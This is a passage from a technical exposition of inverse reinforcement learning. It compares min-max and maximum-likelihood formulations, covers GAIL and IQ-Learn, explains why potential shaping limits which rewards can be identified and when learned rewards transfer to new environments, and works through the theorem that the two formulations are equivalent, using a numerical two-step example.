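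The payoff is linear in the reward, so it meets the minimax theorem's condition on the reward. It may not be concave in the policy's action probabilities, so Ho and Ermon describe each policy by its occupancy measure instead. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a compact convex set, and causal entropy is strictly concave on it. The min-max and max-min values are therefore equal for any convex class of rewards.

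A best reward must exist if the reward class is also compact, but may not if the weights are unbounded. In 27% of samples of ten demonstrations from the two-step example, the expert never takes action a in x at step two, so the objective keeps falling as θx goes to minus infinity.

When both players have a best choice, the two choices form a saddle point, a pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Planning with the learned reward then recovers the saddle point's policy, but only if β is positive. Under the reward (0.5, 0.5) with no entropy bonus, every policy that picks a at step two earns 0.5. A planner could return any of them, including ones that do worse than the expert under (1, 0) or (0, 1). With an entropy bonus, the soft-optimal policy is unique, so it must be the saddle point's policy.

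### The case for min-max

Supporters of this formulation value its protection against the worst reward in the class. After the swap, the learned policy has the smallest worst-case shortfall against the expert, apart from the entropy term. This bounds the learner's loss under any reward in the class, even an unknown one, and a later section gives the bound for finite data. The protection doesn't extend to rewards outside the class. Ho and Ermon warn that with a few badly chosen features, a policy can do at least as well as the expert on all of them and still behave nothing like the expert.

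The policy with maximum causal entropy also minimizes a forecaster's worst-case loss in predicting the expert's actions. The loss for each action the expert takes is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to it, and an opponent may choose any expert with the observed feature totals. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) credit this result to Ziebart and co-authors and prove a more general version in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

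The proof uses the same swap. If the forecaster knew which expert the opponent had chosen, the best forecast would be that expert's own probabilities, and the loss would be the expert's causal entropy. The opponent would therefore choose the matching expert with the highest causal entropy. By the minimax theorem, the game's value is the same when the forecaster has to move first.

In the two-step example, forecasting with the soft-optimal policy for (2, 4) gives an expected loss of 0.721 against every expert with feature totals 0.123 and 0.845. Forecasting with the matching policy that never picks b in x gives a lower expected loss if the expert follows that same policy, but an infinite one if the expert sometimes picks b in x. The guarantee assumes that the forecaster knows the feature totals exactly. With few demonstrations, the true expert may not be among those the opponent can choose.

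The third argument is that the derivation from feature totals does not require the expert to be soft-optimal for some reward, as the maximum-likelihood model does. It uses entropy only to choose among the policies that match the expert's totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not assume that the expert is optimal for any reward in the class. For example, if an expert never picks b in x but has the totals 0.123 and 0.845, the fitted reward is (2, 4), and the learner earns the expert's return under every choice of weights.

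The fitted reward is harder to interpret in that case. This expert's choices in x are not those of a soft-optimal agent with θx = 2, so although this value reproduces the totals, it may not measure what the expert wants. The likelihood can also be fitted to an expert who violates its model, so the two formulations differ mainly in the justification for the estimate.

### Occupancy matching and GAIL

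Good features are hard to choose by hand, so Ho and Ermon allowed every function of state and action as a reward. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and with a discounted infinite horizon.) If nothing else restricts the reward, the learned policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. This is too strict with finite data, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the demonstrations, and a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would never visit those pairs.

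Ho and Ermon therefore added a convex penalty ψ(r) to the reward player's objective. Once the order of the players is reversed, the reward player's part of the problem for a given policy π is

D(π) = max over r of [ expert's return − return of π − ψ(r) ].

D(π) depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and it is the distance between that measure and the expert's. The learner minimises D(π) − β H(π), so the choice of penalty determines which distance it uses. If the penalty is zero inside Abbeel and Ng's reward class and infinite outside it, D(π) is again the distance between feature totals.

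For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that makes D(π), up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the sum of the KL divergences from the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures to their average. It stays finite even when the learner visits state-action pairs that the demonstrations lack.

The divergence also measures how well a classifier can tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. One neural network, the classifier, estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. A second network, the policy, gets a higher reward for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy.

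Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, where it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, the hardest task, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. The two methods with linear rewards did worse than random actions on the Ant robot, which supports the warning about restrictive features. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple robot-arm task. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert from the true reward did.

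GAIL loses two things that the theory provides. The entropy bonus was zero on eight of the nine tasks, so the argument that the best policy for a reward is unique does not apply to those eight. GAIL also does not recover a usable reward, as Mai and colleagues note. If training succeeds completely, the classifier assigns probability one half to every state-action pair, so the reward derived from it is constant.

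### Neural networks on both sides

The minimax theorem does not apply when the reward and policy are neural networks. The average of two reward networks usually can't be represented by a network of the same size, so the class of rewards isn't convex, and neither is the class of policies. The payoff is also neither convex nor concave in the networks' weights. A saddle point may therefore not exist, and even if one does, gradient steps may not find it.

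Gradient steps can fail even in a very simple game. Let one player choose a number u to make the product uv small, while the other chooses v to make it large. The saddle point is at u = v = 0. If both players follow their gradients simultaneously with step size η, each round multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards. (Averaging over rounds can restore convergence in convex problems.)

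Ho and Ermon limited how much the policy could change in each step because noisy gradients could otherwise make training diverge. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes methods of this kind as unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters and small implementation details. Published scores for GAIL on the Humanoid robot are consistent with that description. With a single expert trajectory, GAIL reached 4% of the expert's score in Garg and colleagues' tests but 56% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The teams may have differed in data, code and training time, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from adversarial training.

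### One function instead of two players

Garg and colleagues proposed to remove the second player. The usual procedure starts from a reward and computes the Q-function by planning. Their method, IQ-Learn, starts from a Q-function and reads off the reward:

rₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′).

This is the soft Bellman equation rearranged, with V again the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. Q also determines the soft-optimal policy for that reward, which is the best reply to it. The game therefore becomes an ordinary optimisation over Q, with no inner planning problem to solve. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective they maximise is concave in the table of Q-values and, for suitable penalties, has a unique maximum.

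The search covers all rewards, including ones that a narrower class would exclude. In the two-step example with θ = (2, 4), the Q-value of b at step one is 3.073. Setting it to 4 instead implies a reward of 0.927 for b at step one, where the example allows none. Anyone who knows that the reward has a particular form has to build that into the method separately.

With one demonstration per robot, IQ-Learn achieved 93% to 100% of the expert's return on five simulated robots, while GAIL achieved 4% to 92%. The rewards IQ-Learn recovered for the Hopper robot had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues list one limitation: these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere. IQ-Learn's failure in the transfer test by Zeng and colleagues is consistent with this limitation.

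Some training difficulties remained after the adversary was removed. The concavity result holds for a table of Q-values but not for the weights of a neural network. Garg and colleagues needed extra techniques to stabilise training on the robots, and one of their two penalties was hard to stabilise on complex tasks. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) attributes part of the problem to solving for the policy first. Without entropy, the remaining function of Q can have sharp kinks and be hard to optimise, so IQ-Learn has to rely heavily on regularising both the policy and Q. The paper's algorithm, SPOIL, keeps the two-player problem and solves it differently.

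## Which rewards can be recovered at all

IQ-Learn's rewards are hard to reuse because they depend on the environment's dynamics, and any method that uses demonstrations from only one environment can have the same problem. Even if we know the expert's policy exactly, we can't determine the reward from it. This limits maximum-likelihood and min-max IRL equally.

### Potential shaping

Choose any number ψₜ(s) for each state and step, with zero after the last step. Potential shaping adds to the reward the term

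uₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · ψₜ₊₁(s′),

with the sum over next states. The agent collects ψₜ(s) for being in s, whatever it does there, and pays in advance for the average potential of the states its action may lead to.

Backward induction proves that this leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Suppose that adding u raises the soft value at step t + 1 by ψₜ₊₁. This holds after the last step, where the soft value and ψ are both zero. The Q-value at step t then rises by uₜ(s, a) plus the expected ψₜ₊₁, which equals ψₜ(s). Every action in s gains the same amount, so V also rises by ψₜ(s), and the same argument applies one step earlier. The policy depends only on Q − V, which stays the same.

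Potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. If r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy p, then Q − V = β log p under both rewards, so Q′ − Q = V′ − V. This difference doesn't depend on the action, so we can write it as ψₜ(s). By the soft Bellman equation, a reward is its Q-value minus the expected next value, so r′ − r is ψₜ(s) minus the expected ψₜ₊₁, which is a potential-shaping term.

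The one exception is for states that the agent can't reach. In the two-step example, the agent is never in y at step one, so the reward for y at that step could be anything. Soft-optimal policies give every action a positive probability, so they all reach the same state-action pairs, whatever the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove these results for both finite and continuous states and actions. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping and changes on unreached pairs form an equivalence class, and we can't distinguish between them with any amount of data from the one environment.

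The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so every reward in the class gives the same likelihood. Under any policy, the expected total of u over a run is the average of ψ₁ over starting states, because the later potentials cancel in expectation. Shaping therefore changes J\* and the expert's expected return by the same amount, so their difference in the min-max objective stays the same. If the expert is soft-optimal for one of the candidate rewards, both formulations recover that reward's equivalence class with unlimited data, but neither can distinguish between rewards within it.

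Cao and colleagues describe the class another way: for every choice of value function, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and those values. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With k actions in each of n states, a reward that doesn't vary over time consists of nk numbers, while a policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities. The difference is n numbers, which are the values of the states.

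### Three rewards for one policy

The table gives three rewards for the two-step example with β = 1. The shaped reward adds potentials of 0 for x at step one, 6 for x at step two and −4 for y at step two.

| | Original | Shaped | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, in x, action a | 0 | 4 | −0.328 |
| Step 1, in x, action b | 0 | −1 | −1.274 |
| Step 2, in x, action a | 2 | 8 | −0.127 |
| Step 2, in x, action b | 0 | 6 | −2.127 |
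| Step 2, in y, action a | 4 | 0 | −0.018 |
| Step 2, in y, action b | 0 | −4 | −4.018 |
| Probability of b at step 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| The same, in the swapped environment | 0.869 | 0.000002 | 0.280 |
| Expected original reward, in the swapped environment | 3.64 | 1.76 | 2.37 |

A reader of the shaped column would conclude that the agent's goal is to be in x at step two, but the original reward favours y. The behaviour is the same under both rewards because the shaped reward makes y less attractive and compensates by rewarding the action that leads there.

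The last column is the myopic reward, β log p(a | s). Every equivalence class contains it, because taking ψₜ = −Vₜ turns any reward into Q − V = β log p(a | s). Its soft values are all zero because exp(β log p / β) = p, the probabilities sum to one, and log 1 = 0. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since the immediate payoffs already account for the future.

Those payoffs come from the old environment. Suppose that in a new one, the swapped environment, action a at step one always leaves the agent in x and action b always moves it to y. An agent with the original reward now picks b 87% of the time. With the myopic reward, it still picks b 28% of the time, as it would under any transition law, because every next state has value zero under that reward. Planning with the myopic reward therefore amounts to behavioural cloning. The shaped reward does worse than the clone because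 it sends the agent to x almost every time.

Potential shaping, as Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, leaves the optimal policies unchanged even when the transition law changes. Their reward can depend on the next state, so planning in a new environment averages the potential over the new transition law, and the potential terms still cancel. A shaped reward that depends only on state and action instead contains an average of the potential over the old transition law, which does not cancel in the new environment.

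### Directions without curvature

For linear rewards, θ · φₜ(s, a), the same limit appears in the shape of J\*. Its Hessian H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. For any change of weights v, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the curvature

v · H(θ)v = (1/β) Σ E[ Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ)² ],

with the sum over steps and the average over runs of the soft-optimal policy for θ. Here Aₜ(s, a) is the advantage of action a when the reward is v · φ and there is no entropy bonus: the expected return after taking a in s, minus the average over the actions the policy might take there.

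The curvature is zero only if no action the agent can reach has an advantage over the others. In that case v · φ equals the value of the present state minus the expected value of the next one, which is the formula for potential shaping. The kernel of the Hessian (the directions it sends to zero) therefore consists of exactly those weight changes that amount to shaping or affect only unreached pairs. Neither property depends on θ, so the kernel is the same at every parameter. Villin and colleagues therefore compute the kernel only once, at θ = 0, where the soft-optimal policy is uniform and requires no planning.

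If each of the six reachable pairs in the two-step example has its own weight, the Hessian is a six-by-six matrix with a three-dimensional kernel, one dimension for each of ψ₁(x), ψ₂(x) and ψ₂(y). If the only weights are θx and θy, the kernel contains just the zero vector. Where the curvature is positive, its size affects how precisely a given number of demonstrations determines the weights.

With few demonstrations and random transitions, sampling noise can give the min-max objective a slope along the kernel, so the estimate can drift in directions that would otherwise be flat. Villin and colleagues therefore remove the kernel component from the observed feature totals before fitting.

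### Assumptions that pick one reward

In the two-step example, setting the reward for b at step two to zero forces ψ₂ to be zero in both states. The zero rewards at step one then force ψ₁(x) to be zero too, so only one reward function remains. Economists make a similar assumption when they set the reward of one option, such as buying nothing, to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) covers the general version, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy.

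A researcher can't test such an assumption with demonstrations from one environment, but predictions about another environment depend on it. Suppose the agent's true reward is the shaped one in the table. A researcher who assumes that b always gives zero reward will recover the original reward instead. The researcher will then predict b with probability 0.869 in the swapped environment, where the agent picks it about twice in a million runs.

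Even with the right anchor, errors in the estimated reward carry over into the new environment. Hao and colleagues show that solving for the reward and the new Q-function together, instead of one after the other, cancels the first-order effect of errors in the old environment's Bellman equation. Both procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, so solving jointly improves precision but can't correct a wrong anchor.

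Assumptions about the form of the reward are sometimes easier to defend. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function that doesn't change over time can be recovered up to a constant from one environment, if the horizon is finite, the final payoff is known and different action sequences vary enough in how long the agent spends in each state. In the two-step example, a reward function that doesn't change over time means that shaping must change the rewards in x equally at both steps, so ψ₂(x) = ψ₂(y) and only a constant is undetermined.

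### What a second environment adds

The alternative is to watch the same preferences at work under different dynamics. In the two-step example, let d be the reward for a minus the reward for b at step one, and let Δ be V₂(y) − V₂(x). The expert's log-odds of a over b at step one give a single equation,

d + Δ/2 = 0.946.

The original reward solves it with d = 0 and Δ = 1.891, the shaped reward with d = 5 and Δ = −8.109, and the myopic reward with d = 0.946 and Δ = 0. An expert with the original reward in the swapped environment gives a second equation, d − Δ = −1.891. Only d = 0 and Δ = 1.891 solve both equations, which rules out the shaped and myopic rewards. The reward is then determined up to a constant at each step, which doesn't affect any choice.

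Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents who share a reward but face different transition laws or discount factors. Data from both agents determine the reward up to a constant if no non-trivial shaping is common to both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the data can't identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. A different discount factor helps because it changes the weight on Δ but not on d. For example, an agent who gave step two half weight would have log-odds of d + Δ/4.

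When the policies are estimated, the two environments also need to differ substantially. Suppose the second environment is the original one, except that b leaves the agent in x with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. The second equation becomes d + 0.51Δ, and subtracting the first leaves 0.01Δ, so solving for Δ multiplies any error in the log-odds by 100. With a thousand demonstrations in each environment, the standard error of Δ would be about 10, compared with about 0.08 for the swapped environment. Cao and colleagues note this sensitivity and recommend checking how well conditioned the equations are.

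### When a recovered reward transfers

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several experts who share a reward. Later work credits it with a rank test for whether two environments differ enough to recover that reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can pass this test and still yield a useless reward.

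Their counterexample has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with a reward of 0. In the first environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the second, their only effect is that one action makes staying in the bad state slightly more likely. The sign-flipped reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, yet the two environments pass the rank test however small that effect is. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave the good state. With an entropy weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expert leaves it 34% of the time, while a planner using the flipped reward leaves it 64% of the time.

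The 2024 paper replaces the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment's shaping terms form a linear subspace, and constant rewards belong to all of these subspaces. The second principal angle between two of them is the smallest angle that remains once the constants are set aside. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the resulting policy's shortfall in any new environment is at most

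ε / ( c · sin²(angle / 2) ),

where c depends on the problem but not on the angle.

This c can be extremely small. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound on 1/c includes the factor exp(2R / (β(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward. With R = β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million, so the theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a shortfall. In a gridworld test, one expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind, as the theorem suggests. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments close to the expert's own.

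A learner that can choose where to watch the expert can pick the most informative environments. Villin and colleagues first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then repeatedly pick the environment with the most curvature in directions where the earlier demonstrations had little. After n demonstrations, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have a further error, from directions in the kernel of every available environment. More demonstrations from the same set don't reduce this error.

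The tests used random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten environments to choose from. The table gives the worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. Every pair of environments differed by about the same amount in the "evenly different" sets, while some pairs were much more alike than others in the "unevenly different" sets.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
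|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after cycling | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling only | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Active choice matters mainly when some environments differ more than others, and it works best without the initial cycling that the proof requires. In both kinds of set, a reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy (last two rows), which counts against the usual argument for learning a reward. These results come from small problems with simulated, exactly soft-optimal experts, so they don't establish how often this happens with human demonstrations.

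In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, so the learner can infer that all the ordinary squares the expert can reach are worth the same.

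## Why the two formulations coincide with unlimited data

With either formulation, we can identify a reward from one environment only up to potential shaping. With unlimited data, the two formulations also rank all candidate rewards in the same order, even when none reproduces the expert's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this from an identity that holds for each individual run.

### The identity for one run

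Fix a reward r and a weight β > 0. The soft-optimal policy satisfies β log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) = Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ), and the Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Call that expected value Wₜ, so that Wₜ = Σ Pₜ(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) · Vₜ₊₁(s′). Then

−β log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Wₜ.

The run then moves to one particular state sₜ₊₁, whose value is usually not exactly Wₜ. The transition residual

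δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Wₜ

is the luck in that transition. It is positive when the agent lands somewhere better than it could expect. Substituting Wₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − δₜ gives

−β log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ.

Now add this up over the steps of the run. Each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The value after the last step is zero, and only V₁(s₁) remains. J\*(r) is the average of V₁ over starting states, so V₁(s₁) = J\*(r) + δ₀, where δ₀ is the luck in the starting state. The result is

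[ J\*(r) − Σ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ] + Σ δₜ = β · [ −Σ log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

with residuals from δ₀ up to δ at step T − 1. The first bracket is the min-max loss of the run and the last bracket is its likelihood loss.

The two-step example has six possible runs, so we can check all of them. The table uses θ = (2, 4) and β = 1. The example has a single starting state, so δ₀ is zero.

| First action, state reached, second action | Reward earned | Min-max loss | Residual | Likelihood loss |
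|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, y, a | 4 | 0.346 | 0 | 0.346 |
| a, y, b | 0 | 4.346 | 0 | 4.346 |
| b, x, a | 2 | 2.346 | −0.946 | 1.401 |
| b, x, b | 0 | 4.346 | −0.946 | 3.401 |
| b, y, a | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| b, y, b | 0 | 4.346 | 0.946 | 5.292 |

In every row, the min-max loss plus the residual equals the likelihood loss, up to rounding. The first and fifth runs both earn 4, so they have the same min-max loss. But in the fifth run the agent made the worse first choice and was lucky to reach y. The likelihood loss depends on the choices, so it is higher for that run.

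Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the split of a return into choices and luck a standard decomposition. They cite a 2024 paper by Pan and Schölkopf for the version without entropy.

### Luck averages to zero

Once the agent is in sₜ and has picked aₜ, the environment draws the next state from Pₜ, whichever policy picked the action. The average of Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) is therefore Wₜ, and the average residual is zero. In the example, b leads to x or y with equal probability, and the residuals −0.946 and 0.946 cancel. This holds for any expert, even one that is soft-optimal for a different reward or not soft-optimal for any reward.

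At the population level the residuals therefore drop out. For every reward r,

average min-max loss of r = β × average likelihood loss of r.

Consider an expert who picks a or b by tossing a fair coin at both steps. The first two runs in the table then have probability 1/4 each and the other four have 1/8 each. The expert earns 1.75 on average, so the average min-max loss of θ = (2, 4) is 4.346 − 1.75 = 2.596. The average likelihood loss is

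(0.346 + 4.346)/4 + (1.401 + 3.401 + 1.292 + 5.292)/8 = 2.596.

The two agree even though (2, 4) is a poor description of this expert.

For the expert who is soft-optimal for (2, 4), each of the four candidate rewards compared earlier therefore has the same min-max loss and likelihood loss. The candidate (20, 40) has the largest loss, 3.750, mainly because an agent with those rewards would almost never pick b at step one, while the expert picks it 28% of the time.

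Because the equality holds for every reward, the gradients of the two losses are also proportional, so an exact gradient step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

### What "equivalent" means in the theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call two minimisation problems equivalent if a one-to-one map between their candidates preserves the ordering of the losses. Formally, if the problems are to minimise f(x) and g(y), the map Λ must satisfy g(Λ(x)) = h(f(x)) for some strictly increasing function h. The best candidates of one problem then correspond exactly to the best candidates of the other. For example, minimising a distance is equivalent to minimising its square.

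Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same soft-optimal policy, so the theorem treats each such family of rewards as a single candidate and pairs it with its policy. The first part of the theorem is that, with this pairing, min-max IRL over any class of bounded rewards is equivalent at the population level to maximum-likelihood IRL over the same class. The function h is division by β, which is stronger than the definition requires because it preserves relative differences between losses as well as their order. A reward within ε of the best min-max loss is therefore within ε/β of the best likelihood loss.

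If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, every residual is zero in every run, and the equivalence also holds on finite data.

### The converse: every likelihood fit is a min-max problem

The second part of the theorem starts from policies. Take any class of policies, for instance those that a certain neural network can represent, and fit one to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. This is behavioural cloning, with no reward in sight. Now assign to each policy p its myopic reward, β log p. The policy is soft-optimal for that reward and all the soft values are zero, so J\* and every residual are zero too. The min-max loss of a run is then

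0 − Σ β log pₜ(aₜ | sₜ),

which is β times its likelihood loss.

The argument involves no averaging, so fitting the policy class by likelihood is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards β log p on any dataset, regardless of its size or how random the transitions are. The theorem requires only that the logarithms be bounded. With finitely many states and actions, this means that no policy in the class assigns zero probability to any action.

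The converse also applies to the soft-optimal policies of an ordinary reward class. Maximum-likelihood IRL on finite data is thus min-max IRL with each reward replaced by its myopic version. The third run in the table shows how much this substitution can change the loss. With θ = (2, 4), the original reward's min-max loss is 2.346. The myopic reward with the same policy is −1.274 for the first choice and −0.127 for the second, and J\* is zero, so the loss is 1.401. The two versions of the reward have the same min-max loss when averaged over the expert's true distribution, but their losses may differ on a particular set of demonstrations.

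With unlimited data, behavioural cloning and IRL therefore differ only in the class they search. Restricting that class changes the result only if it excludes every reward that fits the expert.

### The min-max loss as a divergence

The average likelihood loss, as we saw, is the expert's causal entropy, H(E), plus a trajectory KL divergence. Multiplying by β gives

average min-max loss of r = β H(E) + β KL(expert ‖ πᵣ),

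where πᵣ is the soft-optimal policy for r. The entropy term is the same for all candidates. Subtracting the lowest loss in the class from both sides leaves

excess min-max loss = β × excess trajectory KL divergence.

Moving the entropy term to the other side shows that the expert's shortfall in regularised return equals β times the divergence. The shortfall is J\*(r) minus the expert's reward and entropy bonus. For the coin-tossing expert with θ = (2, 4) and β = 1, the shortfall is 4.346 − 1.75 − 1.386 = 1.210, and the divergence is 2.596 − 1.386 = 1.210. β therefore converts between reward and predictability, so with β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 0.1.

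The transition probabilities cancel in the log-ratio, so the divergence is a sum over steps. Each term compares the expert's action probabilities with the policy's, averaged over the states the expert visits at that step.

This argument does not require the model class to contain the expert's policy. For example, one expert never picks b in x at step two but has the same feature totals, 0.123 and 0.845, as the soft-optimal agent for (2, 4). No finite θx makes the probability of b zero, so no policy in the class matches this expert's exactly. The expert's causal entropy is 0.6962.

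| Candidate (θx, θy) | Min-max loss | Likelihood loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.7213 | 0.7213 | 0.0251 |
| (3, 4) | 0.7498 | 0.7498 | 0.0536 |

The reward (2, 4) is the best in the class in every column, and (3, 4) is worse by 0.0285 in each. The divergence at (2, 4) is still 0.0251.

For continuous actions, the KL interpretation requires the expert's entropy to be finite. For example, a controller that always applies one exact steering angle has an entropy of minus infinity, and its divergence from any policy with a probability density is infinite. The two losses are still finite and equal, so the equivalence holds.

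### Earlier versions of the result

Narrower links between the two formulations have been known since the derivation from causal entropy. For a finite horizon and linear rewards, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) conclude in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that gradient methods on their dual problem, whose multipliers are the reward weights, converge to the maximum-likelihood weights.

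The proof requires the feature totals to be achievable. The paper points out that this holds if the expert's totals and the model's both come from the given transition law, which amounts to working at the population level. For totals from small samples, it suggests a penalty on the weights.

Gleave and Toyer give a direct proof for linear rewards by showing that the two gradients are equal. They replace the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that the expert actually reached, which drops the sum of the residuals. They warn that this step isn't valid for a finite sample, but consider it a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

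Zeng and colleagues prove strong duality for an infinite horizon with discounting, again with linear rewards. They show that the likelihood problem is the dual of the causal-entropy problem, and that the lowest likelihood loss equals the highest causal entropy among policies with the expert's feature totals. For example, for the expert in the last table, where there is no discounting, the lowest loss is 0.7213. This is the causal entropy of the soft-optimal policy for (2, 4), which is higher than the expert's own 0.6962.

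The 2026 theorem removes the restriction to linear rewards. The reward class can be a set of neural networks or a list of three hand-written functions, and states and actions can be continuous. Part of this was already implicit in the work of Zeng and colleagues, who use the same cancelling sum to derive the likelihood gradient for nonlinear rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add the general equivalence, the converse, and an exact expression for the gap on finite data.

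Gleave and Toyer observe that the feature-matching justification for maximum likelihood no longer applies when the reward is nonlinear, as with a neural network. The min-max justification still holds because the maximum-likelihood reward is the one under which the expert falls least short of the optimum. But the theorem concerns the game in which the reward player moves first, so the guarantee against the worst reward still generally depends on the reward class being convex.

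### What the equality depends on

The two formulations coincide only if β is positive. At β = 0, a reward of zero minimises the min-max loss for every expert, but that reward gives no unique optimal policy for computing the likelihood. Under a reward with a unique optimal policy, the likelihood loss is infinite if the expert ever deviates from that policy. Both formulations must also use the same β, unless the reward class allows any rescaling.

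**An exact solution of the planning problem.** Suppose an algorithm is still using a policy π that isn't soft-optimal for the current reward. The run identity then has another term, the sum of the soft advantages

Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) − β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ),

where Q and V are now the values of following π. These average to zero over the actions that π would choose, but generally not over the expert's actions.

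For example, let the reward be (2, 4), the expert soft-optimal for it, and the current policy uniform. Using the uniform policy's regularised return of 3.136 in place of J\* gives a min-max loss of 3.136 − 3.625 = −0.489, whereas the policy's likelihood loss is 1.386. The difference of 1.875 is the expert's average total advantage. With exact planning and finitely many actions, the average min-max loss is never negative, because it is a multiple of an average of −log p.

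The residuals average to zero only if the learner computes Wₜ with the transition probabilities that generated the data. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one, which here is the environment.

If the learner plans with an estimated law instead, the mean of each residual is the expected next value under the true law minus the expected next value under the estimated law. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) derive this term for discounted problems in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that it is negligible if the estimated law is accurate for the states and actions in the expert's data.

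The term can make the two estimates differ even with unlimited data. In the two-step example, the true probability that b leaves the agent in x is 0.5, and the expert is soft-optimal for (2, 4). The table gives the fitted rewards when the learner assumes a different probability.

| Assumed probability that b leaves the agent in x | Min-max estimate | Likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (5.7, 3.3) | (1.5, 5.2) |
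| 0.5 | (2.0, 4.0) | (2.0, 4.0) |
| 0.9 | (2.0, 4.0) | (2.5, 3.6) |

Min-max IRL has to match how often the expert takes a in x at step two. If b rarely leads to x, the model can only match this frequency by picking b about 62% of the time, so the fitted reward wrongly favours x over y. Maximum likelihood scores choices in the states the expert reached, and its fitted reward still favours y.

The min-max estimate in the last row is accurate by coincidence. The model overstates the chance of staying in x and understates the chance of picking b, and the two errors nearly cancel. The example gives no reason to think that one formulation is generally more robust to a wrong transition law.

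Many methods add a penalty ψ(r) to keep the reward small or simple. The two formulations then coincide only if the min-max loss includes ψ(r) and the likelihood loss includes ψ(r)/β. For example, with β = 1 and ψ(r) = 0.01(θx² + θy²), penalising only the min-max loss lowers its estimate for the soft-optimal expert from (2, 4) to about (0.8, 2.7), while the likelihood estimate remains (2, 4).

**Matching discount weights.** An agent that discounts future rewards and entropy by a factor γ < 1 per step has Q-values with γ in front of the expected next value. The equation for one step becomes

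−β log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − γ Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ δₜ.

If we multiply the equation for step t by γᵗ⁻¹ before adding up, the values cancel as before, and the right-hand side is the discounted min-max loss plus residuals. If we add up without these weights, the sum still contains

(1 − γ) · [ V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + … ],

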